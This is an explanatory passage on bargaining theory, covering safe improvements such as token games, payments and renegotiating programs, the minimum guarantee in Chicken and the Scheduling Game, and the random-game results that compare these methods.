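The sale must not affect how the agents play. They can't make other promises beforehand that would raise the price, and they shouldn't learn the price until after the game because they could infer from it how likely the buyer thinks they are to dare. They also need enough wealth to pay the 24 units. If no outsider will buy the right, two pairs of agents playing separate games could swap their rights instead.

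### How often these improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from 3×3 to 9×9, or 350,000 in total. They drew every payoff at random between 0 and 1, removed strictly dominated actions, and checked which methods could produce a safe improvement. The table combines the results for all seven sizes. The last column shows the average increase in the two agents' total payoff, assuming every remaining outcome is equally likely.

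| Method | Games with an improvement | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Representatives with altered payoffs | 6.4% | 0.042 |
| Agreement on a single outcome | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6% | 0.049 |
| Altered payoffs with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 |

The method with altered payoffs comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer. An agreement on a single outcome works only if that outcome is at least as good for both agents as every possible default outcome.

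Token games with payments could more often help only one of the agents (33 percent of all games) than both (about 13 percent). Without payments, token games could help both agents in 8 percent of games, and money burning did not increase this share.

The results also depend on which actions we expect agents to avoid. When the researchers removed actions that were worse than some random mixture of other actions, the share of games with an improvement rose from 46.3 to 51.6 percent for token games with payments and from 10.6 to 16.4 percent for money burning.

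Random games may not resemble real disputes, in which failure often leaves both sides far worse off than any agreement would. Dominated actions also become rarer as random games get larger, but people and countries often have wasteful options that they would never choose by default. So the experiment is more useful for comparing the methods than for estimating how often real agents could use them.

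### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues drop the assumption that agents can't estimate what the others will do. In their model, each agent has beliefs about the other's program and submits whichever program it expects to do best. These beliefs may be wrong, so the agents can still fail to agree.

Their Scheduling Game is the earlier example of two programs arranging a meeting. The first slot gives A 3 and B 1, the second gives A 1 and B 3, and the third gives each of them 1. If each program accepts only its owner's favourite slot, both agents get 0.

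The agents can avoid this by submitting programs that renegotiate. Each program contains a default program, which is the one its owner would otherwise have submitted, and a rule that replaces bad outcomes with better ones. It works as follows:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, run the default program against it.
2. If it does, work out what would happen if the two default programs played each other.
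3. Apply both replacement rules to that outcome. If they give the same result, carry it out.
4. If they give different results, keep the default outcome.

In the Scheduling Game, both rules might replace any mismatch with the third slot. The default programs would still demand the first and second slots, but the agents would meet in the third and get 1 each.

An agent has reason to use such a program because the agent does no worse than it would by submitting the default program alone. Its payoff is the same if the other program doesn't renegotiate or has a rule that gives a different result, and at least as high if the rules match.

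This reasoning requires the agent to believe that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If no renegotiation occurs, the other program must treat the agent's program as it would have treated the default program alone. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider this plausible because an opponent usually has no reason to respond differently. They also assume that an agent renegotiates when it expects the same payoff either way.

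### The minimum guarantee

The two replacement rules still have to match. A might want to replace every mismatch with the first slot, while B wants the second. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable replacements. If the sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap, and if they don't, the default outcome stands.

With these programs, each agent can get at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes range from (3, 1) to (1, 3) if the agents can use lotteries, so each agent can get at least 1.

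To reach this guarantee, A adds every outcome that gives B exactly 1 and A at least 1. B adds every outcome that gives A exactly 1 and B at least 1. The only outcome both add is (1, 1). A doesn't weaken its position by adding these outcomes, because none of them gives B more than B would get if A had its way completely.

A's program should add these outcomes only after reading B's program. Suppose B would accept an outcome that gives A 2. If A's set already included (1, 1), the selection rule might choose (1, 1) instead. A's program can avoid this by leaving out (1, 1) when B would accept something better for A.

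The result needs more assumptions about what the agents believe. As before, each agent has to believe that programs that don't renegotiate will treat its program like its default. It also has to believe that adding the outcomes described above won't make the other program withdraw anything it would otherwise have accepted. Finally, if the agents add outcomes that are at least as good for both as the current outcome, the selection rule must not pick one that is worse for either.

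How much the guarantee helps depends on what happens without an agreement. In plain Chicken, each agent's worst efficient payoff is 1, much better than the −9 from a crash. But when A and B divide 100 units, the efficient outcomes include (100, 0) and (0, 100), so the guarantee is 0 for each, which they already get at the disagreement point. If both could also carry out threats that left them at −50, the guarantee would raise each payoff to 0. The guarantee therefore protects agents from the damage of a conflict but doesn't secure the gains from a deal.

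### Do agents play isomorphic games alike?

Token games and altered payoffs are safe only if agents make the same choices in the new game as they would have in the old one. Suppose that in the original game A would have swerved and B would have dared, for payoffs of 1 and 5. If the token game makes A bolder, both might dare and get −2 each, which is worse for both than having no agreement.

In this example, the agents can benefit from the token game even if it makes them dare more often. If each agent dares with probability p, its average payoff is 3 − 12p² in the original game and 4 − 6p² in the token game. If each would have dared one time in six in the original game, they do better on average with the token game unless the probability of daring rises above 47 percent.

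The case for similar play is strongest for agents who care only about the payoffs in the game and whose choices don't depend on labels or scales. A computer program can be designed to meet this condition, for example by converting every game to a standard scale before choosing an action.

People might respond to differences between their payoffs, which the model leaves out. In ultimatum bargaining experiments, responders rejected offers even though accepting would have left them with more money. In the token game, the agent that swerves gets 3 instead of 1 while the other still gets 5, so someone who dislikes being behind might become more willing to swerve. The theory would still apply if the payoffs already included this dislike, but negotiators usually see only the money or territory at stake. The 350,000 random games don't show how people would respond, because nobody played them.

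Renegotiation programs avoid part of this problem. They compute what the default programs would have done and then replace that result, which doesn't require assuming that players act the same way in two different games. But each program must be able to read the other and check whether it follows the right template.

### Does a softer failure encourage harder demands?

As we saw with graded fallbacks, an agent that is protected from the worst outcome might demand more. Economists call this moral hazard.

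In Chicken, the minimum guarantee can leave both agents worse off. Suppose both expect it to replace a crash with (1, 1). If B dares, A gets 1 whether it dares or swerves. If B swerves, A gets 5 by daring and 3 by swerving. Daring is therefore never worse for A than swerving, and the same is true for B. If both dare, each gets 1, whereas without the guarantee each could have expected about 2.7 in the equilibrium where both choose at random.

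This is consistent with the theorem. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under their assumptions about beliefs, an agent loses nothing by adding the fallback to the program it would otherwise submit. But an agent that expects a fallback might choose a more aggressive program to begin with.

The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise says that the set-based program needs to be reworked, because offering the fallback unconditionally invites exploitation. It suggests offering the fallback only to opponents who don't bargain harder against agents that offer one. An opponent that raised its demand would then lose the protection that made the higher demand attractive.

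"Harder" is difficult to define here. One test is whether A makes the same demand when B joins the agreement as when B refuses. If it does, B loses no bargaining power by joining. But suppose A demands 60 of 100 units either way, and would have demanded only 50 if it had known from the start that B would refuse. A passes the test even though the prospect of a fallback has raised its demand. If B does refuse, the higher demand makes a conflict with no fallback more likely.

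A stricter test requires A to demand what it would have demanded if it had known that B wouldn't join. This protects agents who stay outside the agreement, but the group hasn't settled whether it is necessary. Both tests also have the problem, described earlier, of verifying what an agent would have demanded in a different situation.

Surrogate goals might make this easier, because an opponent would only have to verify that the representative has the new goal. If B gives its program the surrogate goal and then lets the program choose its demands, the program has a reason to be careful, because a threat could harm something it values. But B has less reason to hold back if it chooses the demands itself, knowing that any threat will target something it doesn't value.

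DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that the agents choose their programs at the same time. The Center on Long-Term Risk says its unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't depend on this assumption, but the Center hasn't finished checking. An agent that moves first could influence what the other commits to, as in a commitment race.

### Choosing among several improvements

Agents who agree to make failed bargaining less harmful can still disagree about how to do it. In the version of Chicken where B can concede, the agents have up to 2 extra units to share whenever at least one of them swerves. The table compares the agreement described earlier with two others that also preserve the incentives.

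| Agreement | A dares, B swerves | A swerves, B dares | Both swerve | Both dare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 / 1 | 1 / 5 | 3 / 3 | −9 / −9 |
| Move each payoff halfway to 5 | 5 / 3 | 3 / 5 | 4 / 4 | −2 / −2 |
| Give each agent 1 more | 6 / 2 | 2 / 6 | 4 / 4 | −8 / −8 |
| Give A 2 more | 7 / 1 | 3 / 5 | 5 / 3 | −7 / −9 |

Each row improves on the original game, but the agents will rank the rows differently. If A is sure that B will swerve, A prefers the last row, while B would like a similar agreement that gives B 2 more. If both agents fear a crash, they may prefer the halfway agreement. Their preferences depend on the same private beliefs that made ordinary agreements difficult, so each agent again has a reason to misrepresent what it expects. If they can't agree on a row, they play the original game.

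Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured this conflict in their random games. They treated the choice of an improvement as a bargaining problem, with the original game as the disagreement point, and looked at the games where the agents had different favourites and both could gain. The second column shows how much of its largest possible gain an agent gets, on average, when the other agent's favourite improvement is chosen. The third column shows the same average when the agents use the Nash rule.

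| Method | Under the other's favourite | Under the Nash rule |
|---|---|---|
| Altered payoffs | 46% | 82% |
| Token game | 15% | 68% |
| Token game with payments | 9% | 62% |

Payments make improvements more common but also give the agents more to argue about. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules gave similar results to the Nash rule. But these calculations assume that all the remaining outcomes in the original game are equally likely, and that each agent knows how much the other would gain, which real agents would not know.

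The minimum guarantee solves part of this problem, since agents can reach it without agreeing on one particular improvement. The selection rule doesn't create a new dispute, because an agent that dislikes the rule can adjust its set of acceptable outcomes, so the agents can reach the same results under any rule.

But DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that renegotiation can't guarantee much more than this, even if the programs renegotiate for many rounds and improve the outcome in each one. If each agent expects the other to offer nearly everything in the last round, each makes only tiny concessions before then. In the Scheduling Game, two such programs could finish only slightly above 1 each, while a coin toss between the first two slots would give each agent 2 on average.
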